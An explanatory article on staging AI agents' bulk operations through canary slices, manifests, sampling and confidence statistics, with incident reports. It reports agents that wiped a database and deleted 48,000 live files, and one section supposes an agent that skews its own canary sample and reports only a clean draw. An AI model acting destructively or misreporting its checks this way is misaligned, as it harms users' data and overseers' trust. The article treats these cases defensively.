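# Canary and staged execution of bulk operations by AI agents

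## What it means to stage a bulk action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which let it change files, databases and online accounts as well as write text. Much of the work people give agents consists of bulk operations, which apply one intended change to many targets, such as correcting a field in every customer record or updating a library across all of a company's code. Each target is called an item. The agent can change every item in one run, or it can change a few, check the results, and then move on to larger groups. The second approach is called staged execution, and the first few items are the canary slice.

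Suppose a company stores the billing addresses of 10,000 customers, 1,500 of whom live in Germany, each as a single line of text. A new invoicing program needs street, town, postcode and country in separate fields, so an employee asks an agent to correct the format. The agent writes a short script that splits each line at the commas and puts the pieces into the four fields in order. This works for "12 Mill Lane, Leeds, LS1 4AB, United Kingdom". In a German address such as "Torstraße 5, 10115 Berlin, Germany", the postcode comes before the town with no comma between them, so the script puts "10115 Berlin" in the town field and "Germany" in the postcode field, and leaves the country field empty.

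If the script updates every record at once, it finishes within a minute or so and reports 10,000 successful writes, because the database accepted every one. The company learns about the 1,500 bad addresses when invoices start to fail.

In a staged run the agent begins by saving a manifest, the fixed list of items and intended changes that the whole operation works from, and keeps the old addresses with it. It picks 20 records from the manifest at random, converts them and stops. About three of the 20 will be German, and anyone who lays the new fields beside the old lines can see the mistake. The agent restores the 20 records, corrects the script and starts again with 20 records, then 200, then 2,000, then the remaining 7,780. Each step is a stage and ends in a check. The decision to go on to the next stage is promotion. How much the company has to repair depends on the stage after which someone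 notices the error:

| Stage | Records changed in this stage | Records changed so far | Wrong addresses so far (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 33 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,220 | 333 |
| 4 | 7,780 | 10,000 | 1,500 |

Staging limits how many records a wrong script reaches, but it doesn't make the script less likely to be wrong. The limit works only if a person or program checks the results between stages.

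Some errors also take time to appear. If the company sends invoices at the end of the month, checking the records on the 10th will not reveal that the invoicing program rejects them. The waiting period after a stage is called its bake time. During this time, the database contains both changed and unchanged records, so every program that reads addresses has to handle both formats. The unchanged records can serve as a control group, a comparable set against which to judge the changed ones. If invoices fail for 15 percent of the customers whose addresses were converted and 1 percent of the others, the conversion is the likely cause.

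### From software releases to lists of items

The term "canary" comes from coal mining. Miners took canaries underground because the birds are small and breathe fast, so gas affects them before it affects people. Software engineers borrowed the idea for releases. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. A small part of the service gets the new version, and the rest, the control, keeps the old one. In Google's example, a defective version fails 20 percent of the requests it receives. If it receives 5 percent of the traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail, and engineers can compare the two groups and withdraw the new version before it spreads.

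System administrators have long staged actions on lists of machines in much the same way. Ansible is a tool that runs the same commands on many servers. Its *Controlling playbook execution* page explains that an administrator can give a list of batch sizes, and the tool finishes each batch before it starts the next. If the administrator sets no batch size, the tool treats every server on the list as one batch, according to Ansible's *Delegation, Rolling Updates, and Local Actions*. The same page describes a failure limit. With batches of ten and a limit of 30 percent, the run stops if more than three servers in a batch fail. Such a limit counts only the failures that the tool registers, so it would never stop the comma script, whose writes to the database all succeed.

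Changing records differs from releasing software in several ways, most of which make a canary harder to use. A web service keeps receiving requests for as long as it runs, but the billing job has only 10,000 items. The first three stages use 2,220 of them, and if an error is found late in the fourth, few records remain untouched. A bulk operation also usually changes each item once, so converting 20 addresses gives engineers only 20 results to inspect, whereas a server with a faulty release keeps producing failures they can measure. Withdrawing the release lets requests succeed again, but a badly converted address stays wrong until someone repairs it.

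A bulk action may also lack a natural control group. If the manifest lists only the addresses in a broken format, the records outside it were already healthy and make a poor comparison. The unchanged records inside the manifest are better, but their number shrinks with each stage until none remain. The obvious substitute is to compare the same records before and after the change, but Google calls that method risky because so much else changes with time. For example, after a Monday release, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

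Bulk actions differ from software releases most in how they are undone. Engineers can withdraw a release by putting the old program back, but deleting the comma script does not restore the addresses it has already rewritten. Only the saved originals can do that. Software teams have the same problem when a release changes stored data. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, gives the example of a program that starts to compress the data it saves. Once it has written some compressed data, engineers can't go back to the old version, which cannot read it. Amazon's engineers therefore make such a change in two stages. They first update every server to read both formats while still writing the old one. After a bake period, usually a few days, they let the servers write the new format. In the billing job, the invoicing program likewise has to be able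 to read both kinds of address before the agent converts the first record.

### Four practices that resemble staging

In writing about agents, "canary" often refers to releasing the agent itself, whereas a canary slice tests one job, with its own script and list. After changing an agent's model or instructions, a developer sends a small share of users to the new version and monitors the results. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends this, along with blocking versions that miss thresholds for measures such as correct tool choice and automatically restoring the previous version within minutes. Because a gradual release covers all kinds of work, it can reveal that the new version picks the wrong tool in one request out of fifty, which a slice of 20 address conversions would probably miss. But a version that has passed every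 threshold can still write the comma script. If 5 percent of users have the new version and the billing company is among them, all 10,000 of its records change at once, and going back to the old version does not repair them.

A dry run lists the intended changes without making them. It can therefore safely cover all 10,000 records, and a search of its output for empty country fields would find even a single odd address that a slice of 20 would almost certainly miss. However, it doesn't show the side effects of writing the changes. If the customer database emails people whenever their address changes, for example, a dry run would not reveal this because it triggers no emails. A canary slice could reveal it while confusing only 20 customers instead of 10,000.

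A test in a copy of the system can also run at full length, and the company can let it fail. If 10,000 writes in a minute would lock up the database, the test locks up only the copy, whereas a slice of 20 writes is too small to reveal the problem. But copies differ from the original. As Brooker (2022) puts it, the real world is "more complex and weirder" than any testing program. AWS reports that one test environment had a single server for each service, so old and new versions never ran side by side, and the test missed an error that later appeared in production. Converting every record in a copy at once leaves the same gap, because the copy never spends time with only some of its records converted. Google warns that artificial traffic may cause a billing system to charge real credit cards. A tester who removes the charging step leaves that step untested.

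Human approval of the whole job lets a person review the plan before anything runs. Firmhouse's *Approving operations* describes an agent for subscription businesses that can prepare a batch operation, such as replacing a sold-out product in every affected subscription, but cannot run it. A person first reviews the affected records and the proposed changes. In the billing company, the reviewer may know that the accountants want some records left alone until an audit ends. A canary slice would not reveal this, because its 20 conversions would come out as intended. But the reviewer may well read the comma script and find it sensible without thinking of Germany, a problem that the first 20 results would show.

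One well-documented failure, involving no AI, got past a review, a test environment and a small first run. Atlassian (2022), which makes the project-tracking software Jira, wanted to delete an obsolete app from its customers' sites. Through a misunderstanding, one team gave another the identifiers of the sites instead of those of the app. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and did not warn which it was about to delete. Reviewers checked how the script called the interface but not the identifiers. The test environment did not contain those identifiers, so the test could not expose the mix-up. The engineers then ran the script on 30 live sites, where it removed only the app. The next run deleted 883 entire sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

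The run on 30 sites was in effect a canary slice, but it succeeded because its identifiers came from an earlier, correct list, so it did not test the later one. The canary slice and the remainder have to come from the same manifest for the check on the slice to apply to the rest of the operation. A dry run that printed "site" or "app" beside each identifier would probably also have exposed the mistake.

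A manifest fixes which items the operation will touch, but their contents can still change. AWS's *Creating an S3 Batch Operations job*, the manual for a tool that applies one operation to as many as billions of stored objects, uses "manifest" in this sense and warns that the job takes no snapshot. If someone overwrites an object during the run, the operation acts on the new version unless the manifest specifies a version. The billing manifest should therefore hold each record's old address as well as its number, so that the agent can detect when a customer has moved since the job began.

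### One script or many separate judgments

So far the agent has written one script that treats all records alike. It could instead read each address and decide how to divide it. Some products already support this. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental feature of the coding agent Codex that takes a table, starts a separate worker agent for each row and exports the results when the batch finishes. GitHub's *Batch ops* shows an agent going through a project's issues (bug reports and requests) in groups of fixed size and deciding which labels each issue needs. Such groups become stages only if something checks each group before the next begins.

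A canary slice reveals much more about a script than about an agent that judges each address separately. The comma script handles every address of the same form in the same way, so a single German address in the slice shows how it will handle all 1,500, and one correction fixes them all. The slice may still omit a form that matters. An agent will probably convert most German addresses correctly, as well as oddities that no script was written to handle, such as a line ending in "(ring the neighbour's bell)". But it may convert nineteen similar addresses correctly and garble the twentieth, so a slice without errors rules out much less. Rewording the agent's instructions may fix some errors and introduce others.

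The two methods can also be combined. For large code migrations, Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, suggests having the agent save a list of, for example, 2,000 files, and writing a script that loops through the list and calls the model on each file. Because the model makes a separate judgment for each file, its errors are scattered even though a script runs the loop. The guide advises refining the instructions on the first two or three files and then running the full set. This is a staged operation with a very small canary slice, but the newly revised instructions have not themselves been checked before the full run.

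### Speed and attention

Bulk mistakes predate agents, but agents leave less time to catch them. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), summarising a report by TechRadar, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, deleting the 10,000 billing records would take about 21 seconds. Atlassian's script was slower, and people still did not catch it in time. The first customer complained eight minutes into the run, monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and Atlassian opened its incident process 16 minutes after the script had finished. Having someone watch the run and stop it by hand is therefore a weak safeguard, and the pause has to be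 planned before the run starts. A planned pause does not help with a single command that erases a whole database, because there is no first item to check.

A bulk action takes longer when agents judge each record separately. Codex runs at most six agents at a time by default, so at a minute per record the billing job would last more than a day. That leaves ample time to intervene, but hardly anyone will watch for that long. Asking a person to approve every change does not solve this. Claude Code by default requests permission for actions that might modify the user's system, and Anthropic concedes that "after the tenth approval you're not really reviewing anymore". Staging requires less attention and directs it to where it is most useful. A person can carefully compare 20 addresses with their originals in a few minutes.

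Specialists in network and cloud operations have begun to call for staged execution. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's changes to live systems should pass policy checks and then a canary rollout with preset rollback triggers. Their survey found fairly strong evidence on agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence on agents that carry out changes. Much of the case for staging an agent's work therefore rests on experience with software releases and on the statistics of sampling.

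## Choosing which items go first

In the billing job, the agent chose its first 20 records at random. That sample could include the company's largest customer, whose monthly invoice may be worth more than the other 19 combined. The company would rather try the script on its own test accounts, but those probably all carry the head-office address, and a script that converts this address correctly may still fail on every German address.

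The slice should resemble the whole manifest but contain items whose damage matters little, and few items meet both demands. Google describes a similar conflict in software releases, where a canary must receive enough traffic, for long enough and at busy enough times, to represent the whole service. Google acknowledges that these requirements "can be mutually at odds". According to New Relic, which sells monitoring software, Google engineer Davidovič (2018) said in the talk *Canarying Well* that a larger canary represents the population better but does more harm if the change is bad. In a bulk operation, the agent can choose which items go first because it has the full list before it changes any of them. Web services mostly lack this choice because engineers can't know which requests will reach a new release.

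### Four selection rules

*Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, mentions two ways to choose the first users of new software: a random sample, or the company's own employees. Thoughtworks' *1% canary* (2024) describes picking about 1 percent of users from across the various user categories, which amounts to stratified sampling. Engineers can also pick the items most likely to go wrong. Each rule gives the billing company a different slice:

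| Rule | First 20 billing records | Can reveal | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 20 from the manifest | Common errors, including ones nobody foresaw | Errors in rare formats |
| Stratified | Some from every address format | Errors confined to one known format, even a rare one | Errors in kinds of record that nobody thought to separate |
| Deliberately difficult | Longest lines, most commas, missing parts | Inputs that the script cannot handle | How often ordinary records fail |
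| Low-stakes | Test and staff accounts | Gross mistakes and surprising side effects | Problems that only real customers' data cause |

Of these rules, only random sampling lets the operator estimate the share of bad records in the whole manifest from the share in the slice. But a random sample can miss rare formats. If 50 of the 10,000 addresses contain a "care of" line, a draw of 20 will probably include none (see the calculation in the next section).

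Stratified sampling requires a way to group the records before the agent converts them. In the billing job, country is the obvious category, but it is inside the line of text that the script is supposed to split, so counting commas works better. The Leeds address has three commas and the Berlin address has two, so a slice with ten records from each group exposes the mistake even if nobody expected German addresses to cause a problem. The estimated failure rate for the whole manifest should then weight each group by its share of the records. If all ten two-comma addresses fail and the other ten succeed, half the slice is wrong, but two-comma addresses make up only 15 percent of the manifest, so the estimate is 0.15 × 100 percent + 0.85 × 0 percent = 15 percent.

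Difficult items expose faults quickly. Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up websites. In The Register's *Cloudflare gave everyone a 30-minute break from a chunk of the internet* (2019), Cloudflare's technology chief says that a small group of customers who "do naughty things" with the service receive updates early. A change that works for them will probably work for ordinary customers too. But failures among difficult items don't show how many of the other items will fail, and a script revised to handle odd addresses may no longer work on plain ones.

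Starting with low-stakes items is a good way to find side effects. If the database emails people whenever their address changes, starting with internal accounts means that only the company's own staff receive the emails. However, internal accounts tend to be few, tidy and recently created, so they may not show how the operation will affect the rest. A later section discusses an owner who tested an agent on a small inbox and was misled about how it would treat the real one.

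### Why a sequence works better

Because the rules have different weaknesses, a company can use them in turn, starting where mistakes would do the least harm. Cloudflare released its software this way in 2019. According to Willison (2019), a new version went first to a location that served the company's employees, then to locations reserved for customers on the free plan, and then to a final canary stage. Cloudflare named the first stage DOG, after "dogfooding" (using one's own product), and the second PIG, after guinea pigs.

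The billing company might start with ten staff accounts. If the script blanks every field or sends unwanted emails, the people affected can report it in person. The agent then picks 20 difficult records, based on unusual length or number of commas, and converts those. Several are German, and they fail. The agent restores them, corrects the script and repeats both stages before converting a random sample.

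The random sample should come last because it has to test the final script. An agent that has corrected a script until 20 particular addresses come out right has shown that the script works on those 20, and perhaps on little else. A random sample of the records it has not yet touched is a fairer test, and the result applies to the group that the next stages will change. Running the random sample first would also have exposed ordinary customers to mistakes that the company could have found on its own staff accounts.

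Processing items in sequence takes longer, and in an emergency someone will want to skip it. On 2 July 2019 Cloudflare released new rules for its firewall, which blocks malicious traffic, to every server at once. The rules ran in a test mode that measured their effect on real traffic without blocking any of it, but one contained a search pattern so inefficient that it used all the processor capacity on every machine. At the worst point, traffic through the company fell by 82 percent, according to The Register. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) quotes Cloudflare's explanation that firewall rules bypassed its gradual release process by design, so that the company could respond to new attacks within seconds. Cloudflare's procedures also let engineers release rules this way when there was no emergency.

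### The Atlassian deletion

A sequence can also fail when every stage goes ahead as planned, if the early stages test something different from the later ones. This happened in the Atlassian deletion of April 2022, described in the first section. The first run used correct app identifiers for 30 sites, but the next used site identifiers for 883. In Atlassian's terms, a site is a container for a customer's products, so each wrong identifier removed all the products in that site. The script worked through the list in order, and the first customer lost its site almost as soon as the run began.

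Customers soon noticed, but the deletion had disrupted the usual way to report problems. The support form required a valid site address, which most of them no longer had, and the script had also erased the contact details of the sites' administrators. One customer filed a ticket during the run, but Atlassian's engineers didn't connect it with the script until 52 minutes after the run ended.

If the script had stopped after deleting one site, Atlassian's engineers could have restored it with a procedure they already had. They had no procedure for restoring hundreds. Their first method took about 70 steps and created a new site for each lost one. The new sites had new identifiers, so the engineers had to replace the old ones wherever other systems had stored them. Each batch took about 48 hours, and at that pace the work would have taken three weeks, so they developed a second method that kept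 the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site. They restored 112 sites with the first method and 771 with the second.

Every entry on the second list was wrong, so running any one of them first would have exposed the mistake, provided that someone checked whether the site still existed. This could even have been done without affecting a customer, since Atlassian's early estimate implies that about 180 of the 883 sites were its own. In its review, the company promised to test every new deletion on its own sites first and then move customers through the process gradually. Atlassian later reported that it had also reduced the number of services that can delete sites and begun to introduce delayed deletion.

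### The same list, code path and permissions

The run on 30 sites used the right script with a list that differed from the final one. A slice can also mislead if it goes through different software or runs under a different account, so its list, software and account all have to match the rest of the operation.

An agent can easily change the code path without anyone noticing. It might convert the first 20 billing records one at a time through the customer database's ordinary interface, find this slow, and write a bulk import for the other 9,980. The interface may refuse a record with an empty country field while the import accepts it, so success with the first 20 records is little evidence that the import works correctly. Cloudflare had a similar gap for years. After its 2019 failure, it still sent some configuration changes to its whole network almost instantly, although it released software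 in stages. InfoQ (2026) reports that such changes caused two more failures in late 2025. The one on 18 November disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the one on 5 December affected roughly 28 percent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. After these failures, Cloudflare planned to require the same kind of staged release for configuration changes as for software.

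Permissions can also hide an error. Suppose the agent runs the slice under an account that can edit addresses but not delete customers, and the script contains a mistaken delete command. If the script ignores the permission error and continues, the slice appears to succeed. If an administrator then gives the agent a more powerful account to speed up the full run, the command deletes customers.

Software can enforce the use of the same manifest, script and account at every stage. Before the first stage, it can compute a checksum (a short code that changes if a file's contents change) for both the manifest and the script. It then blocks any later stage if either checksum or the account name has changed. After a legitimate correction, the agent has to start again with a new slice.

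### What counts as one item

So far one item has meant one record, but a larger unit is often better because things that depend on each other break together. Suppose another company has 2,500 customers with four linked records each, again 10,000 records, and its agent stages the change record by record in random order. After the third stage it has converted 2,220 records, or 22 percent. A given customer then has about a 37 percent chance (0.778⁴) of having no converted records and about a 0.2 percent chance (0.222⁴) of having all four converted. That leaves about 63 percent of customers, nearly 1,600, with some records in the new format and some in the old.

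This can lead the company to abandon a good script or miss a real problem. If the ordering program rejects an order when the billing and delivery addresses don't match, it will reject orders from customers whose records the script converted correctly. A clean-up program, on the other hand, might treat four converted addresses as duplicates and delete three of them, but only once all four have the same format. After 2,220 conversions, only about six customers have all four addresses converted, and after the first 20 there are almost certainly none. If the agent stages by customer instead, the same amount of work converts 555 customers completely and leaves the rest unchanged.

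The right unit for choosing the first items is the smallest group that can fail as a whole. For a spelling correction, that may be a single record. Large databases often split their data into shards, parts that run on separate servers, and a write that locks a shard makes every customer on it wait. If a database has ten shards, a first slice of 20 records spread across them could lock all ten, while taking the 20 from one shard leaves the other nine working. For a code change, the unit is usually the repository, since a program with only half its files updated may not run at all.

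Cloud companies choose their units this way. AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends starting each wave of a release with a single "box", which may be one server or one isolated section of a service. In its own releases, AWS avoids changing more than one Availability Zone in a region at a time. Each zone is a group of data centres meant to keep working when other zones fail, which it can't do if the same faulty change reaches all of them. Cloudflare has combined such boundaries with the low-stakes rule. It runs separate copies of one of its main services for different groups of customers, and first changes the copy that serves only free customers. A crash there leaves the paying customers' copies running.

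Larger units, however, give fewer independent results. An agent that converts 2,000 records in one region has tested its script on many records but has seen the change's effect on only one region. Records from the same customer also tend to share a format, so 20 of them may reveal little more than one would. The company should count customers or regions as well as records when it judges how much a stage has tested.

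### Items that reach beyond themselves

Some items affect things that are not on the manifest. In a mailing, one address may be a distribution list that forwards to 400 people, so a slice of 20 addresses reaches 419. The deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026 is a more destructive case. It rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

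Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), published on the Russian security site SecurityLab, is the fullest report of the incident. The developer had asked the agent, Claude Code, to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the damage made the project's version history unrecoverable, and the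 developer had no current copy elsewhere.

A random sample of 20 files from everything the script was about to delete would almost certainly have included live ones, which by the developer's count made up 87 percent of the deleted files. But a sample that contains an error is useful only if the check can detect it. A file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the name of the mirror folder, so the 20 paths would have looked right. After the deletion, the files would have been gone from the mirror, as expected, so checking there would not have revealed the error either. The check had to cover the live project, for instance by counting its files before and after the stage.

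If the agent had staged by folder, the slice would have needed to include a junction to expose the problem. A random handful of folders might have contained none, but the rule of deliberately choosing difficult items would have included one. Each junction led on average to about 79 live files, so the developer would have lost dozens of files instead of 48,218, unless the first junction led to the version history. A dry run would have been safer still, because a program that looked up the real location of every path and flagged those outside the mirror could have found all 614 junctions without deleting anything.

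Running a bulk operation on one item first can sometimes do as much damage as running it on all of them. Gizmochina (2026) describes a script, written by OpenAI's Codex, that was supposed to remove temporary folders left by Python but deleted the contents of an entire drive because of a misplaced character in the path. If the path was already wrong for the first folder, running the script on that folder alone would have done all the damage. Only a limit on what the script can access helps in such cases. Claude Code has a sandbox that confines commands to permitted files, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer.

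Before the random draw, the agent or another program should look up what each item connects to, such as the links in a folder, the members of a mailing list, or the records that refer to a customer. The draw should exclude items that affect many other things. The company can back up what those items affect and run each one as its own stage.

### Who makes the draw

An agent that chooses its own slice can spoil the test without intending to deceive. It may take the first 20 rows. In a table sorted by customer number, those are the earliest customers, and none of them is German if the company entered Germany only last year. The agent may also choose the records it looked at while writing the script, which are the ones the script is most likely to convert correctly. If the slice fails, it may draw another and report only the clean one. And if its training rewarded finished tasks, it could tend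 to pick records that let the run continue.

The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, can make the draw instead. Random draws on a computer usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed with the same list always produces the same draw. The harness first saves the manifest so that the agent can no longer edit it, then generates a seed, logs it and shuffles the list. The first 20 entries form the slice, the next 200 the second stage, and so on. Anyone with the manifest and the seed can repeat the shuffle and confirm that the agent converted those 20 records and no others. The harness must save the manifest before generating the seed, because an agent that knew the seed in advance could arrange the manifest so that easy records came out first.

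If the slice fails and the agent corrects the script, the harness takes the next 20 entries in the shuffled order, so that the corrected script runs on records nobody used to correct it. The harness also logs every draw, including the failed ones.

Because the agent wrote the script, it may be the best judge of which addresses will cause trouble, and the harness can let it nominate difficult records for an earlier stage. The harness adds these records to the random draw without replacing any part of it. A random draw cannot include records that the agent left off the manifest, so the company should also compare the length of the manifest with a separate count from the database.

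## How many items it takes to reveal a rare error

The first 20 billing records exposed the comma script because German addresses make up 15 percent of the manifest. A rarer problem needs a larger slice, and a short calculation shows how much larger. If an error affects a share p of the items, a randomly chosen item escapes it with probability 1 − p. Two items both escape it with probability (1 − p)², and n items all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a slice of n items contains at least one error is therefore

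1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the German addresses, p is 0.15, so a slice of 20 has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of containing at least one. For the 50 addresses with a "care of" line, p is 0.005 and the chance drops to 9.5 percent.

Suppose the corrected script still garbles 10 of the 10,000 addresses because a building name adds an extra comma. The error rate p is now 0.1 percent, and a slice of 100 records has only a 9.5 percent chance of containing at least one garbled address. A slice of n records has a 95 percent chance when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 records.

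| Error rate | Chance that 20 items show it | Chance that 100 items show it | Chance that 1,000 items show it | Items needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 19 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

### What a clean slice rules out

In practice, the company doesn't know p. It has a slice without errors and wants to know how many bad records the rest might contain. It can estimate this by fixing n in the same equation and solving for p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the result is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n items without an error, an error rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible at 95 percent confidence.

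The usual source for the rule of three is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have seen no deaths from an operation in more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the rule's limit is slightly too high. After 20 records without an error, it gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 15 percent on the error rate, while the exact limit is 13.9 percent.

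By this rule, if an agent changes 100 of 100,000 records and all 100 are correct, the error rate could still be 3 percent, or about 3,000 bad records in the full set. A manifest with that many bad records would produce a clean slice of 100 about one time in twenty, though a clean slice does not mean that 3,000 records are likely to be bad.

Only records that the final script converted count towards n, so any fix to the script resets the count to zero.

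Prior knowledge can lower the upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reuse an example from the 1983 article, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the rate of serious reactions could be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times the 0.15 percent known for the old agent. But doctors would hardly have expected the new agent to be that much worse. Winkler and colleagues assume beforehand that its rate is probably near the old one and has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, the upper limit drops to 0.11 percent.

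Much of that reassurance comes from the assumption, however. A company can reasonably assume something similar about a script that has already converted 50,000 addresses for another department. It has little basis for doing so when an agent wrote the script an hour ago, and the rule of three is the safer guide in that case.

### Short lists and long ones

The formula so far treats the manifest as endless. With a real list, every record the agent converts leaves fewer in which an error can hide. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, written by a US national laboratory for people who search buildings for contamination, gives the exact version. If D of N items are bad, a random slice of n contains at least one of them with probability

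1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the share of all possible slices that happen to avoid every bad item.

With 10 bad records among 10,000 and a slice of 500, the result is 40 percent. A shortcut gives nearly the same figure. Each bad record has a 5 percent chance of being in the slice, so all ten stay out of it with probability of about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. The endless-list formula gives 39 percent, so the correction hardly matters for a slice this small. It matters more for large ones. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derive a formula that election officials can work out on a pocket calculator. To find at least one of b bad items among N with confidence c, they sample

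(N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

items, rounded up. For the ten bad addresses this comes to 2,588 records instead of 2,995.

Before its last stage, the billing company has converted 2,220 records, all correctly. By the same reasoning, if the manifest contained 11 bad records, the chance that all of them were among the other 7,780 would be about 0.778¹¹, or 6 percent, so the company can't rule that out. If only one record in the manifest is bad, the chance that a random slice includes it equals the slice's share of the list, which is 5 percent for a slice of 500.

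A canary's chance of revealing a rare error depends mostly on how many items it contains, though people often size canaries as a percentage of the list. Aslam and colleagues compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. They criticise rules such as California's, which requires officials to audit 1 percent of the vote in every case. If an error affects 0.1 percent of items, a 1 percent canary has a 9.5 percent chance of revealing it on a list of 10,000 and is almost certain to reveal it on a list of a million.

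### Records that fail together

Twenty records from one customer may reveal little more than one record if they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one record's failure doesn't help predict whether the customer's other records will fail, and 1 if all of a customer's records succeed or fail together.

Take m records from one customer, and let σ² be the variance of a single result. If the results were independent, their sum would have variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the total mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor in brackets shows how much information the overlap costs. A sample of n records, m from each customer, therefore estimates the failure rate only as precisely as

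n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent records would. For 100 records from 5 customers, with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 records count as about 15. Adding more records from the same five customers barely helps, since even an unlimited number would count as no more than 17. One record from each of 100 customers counts as the full 100.

If 1 percent of records are bad, checking 100 independent records has a 63 percent chance of revealing the problem, and checking 15 has a 14 percent chance. The 14 percent figure is only a rough guide to the clustered sample, because the divisor is strictly valid only for estimating a rate. The true chance depends on how the bad records are spread within each customer's records and may be somewhat higher.

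### How fast the stages can grow

No first slice of practical size will reveal every rare error, so checks at later stages have to catch some of them. The company then has to decide how quickly to increase the size of each stage. Increasing it slowly limits the damage from an error but adds more stages, each with another check and another wait.

Suppose the total number of converted records grows by a factor k at each stage, and the company finds every error at the end of the stage in which it occurs and halts at once. If the total so far is T, the next stage adds (k − 1)T records. The agent reaches that stage only if all T earlier records were correct, which has probability (1 − p)ᵀ, or about e^(−pT). The stage therefore adds, on average,

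p × (k − 1)T × e^(−pT)

bad records to the expected total. Writing x for pT turns this into (k − 1) × x × e^(−x), and the expected damage is the sum of such terms over all stages, where x grows by the factor k each time.

The sum depends slightly on where the stage boundaries fall. One plan may stop just after an error typically appears, another just before. Averaging over starting sizes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, removes this effect and turns the sum into an integral. The integral of e^(−x) from zero to infinity is 1, which leaves

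(k − 1) / ln k

as the average number of bad records when the run halts. The error rate has dropped out. A rarer error takes longer to show itself, so the agent converts more records before it halts, but a smaller share of them are bad, and the two effects cancel.

| Growth in the total at each stage | Average bad records at the halt | Stages needed to go from 20 to 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
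| 2 times | 1.4 | 10 |
| 3 times | 1.8 | 7 |
| 5 times | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 times | 3.9 | 4 |
| 100 times | 21.5 | 3 |

If each stage needs a day of bake time, doubling the stage size each time instead of increasing it tenfold adds six days and damages about two and a half fewer records. The extra time isn't worth it for mis-split addresses, but it may be for payments to the wrong account. Increasing the size a hundredfold takes only one day less than increasing it tenfold and does more than five times the damage.

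The result holds only if the first slice is small enough that it probably contains no error and the manifest is long enough that an error nearly always turns up before the end. Even then it is an average. For a plan with tenfold growth, the expected number of bad records is between about 3.5 and 4.3, depending on where the boundaries fall, while for doubling it hardly varies. Individual runs vary much more. With an error rate of 1 percent and stages ending at 20, 200, 2,000 and 10,000 records, the agent produces about 4 bad records on average, compared with 100 if it converts everything at once. But in 13 percent of runs the first 200 records all come out right, and the next stage then produces about 18 bad ones.

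### What the formulas assume

These results rest on seven assumptions, and each of them can fail:

1. The slice comes from the same population as the rest, unlike Atlassian's first run.
2. The error rate stays constant, and errors are independent of each other. An agent that judges records one by one may get worse as the run goes on, and records from one customer may fail together.
3. Items don't affect one another. A database that handles 20 writes easily may lock up under 10,000.
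4. The check detects every error. If it detects only half of them, p in the formulas becomes p/2.
5. Each error shows before the next stage begins. Faults that surface only in month-end invoices may not.
6. The company can bear the harm done in the slice. Twenty confidential letters sent to the wrong people may already be too many.
7. The agent can halt safely. Some programs may not cope with a mixture of changed and unchanged records.

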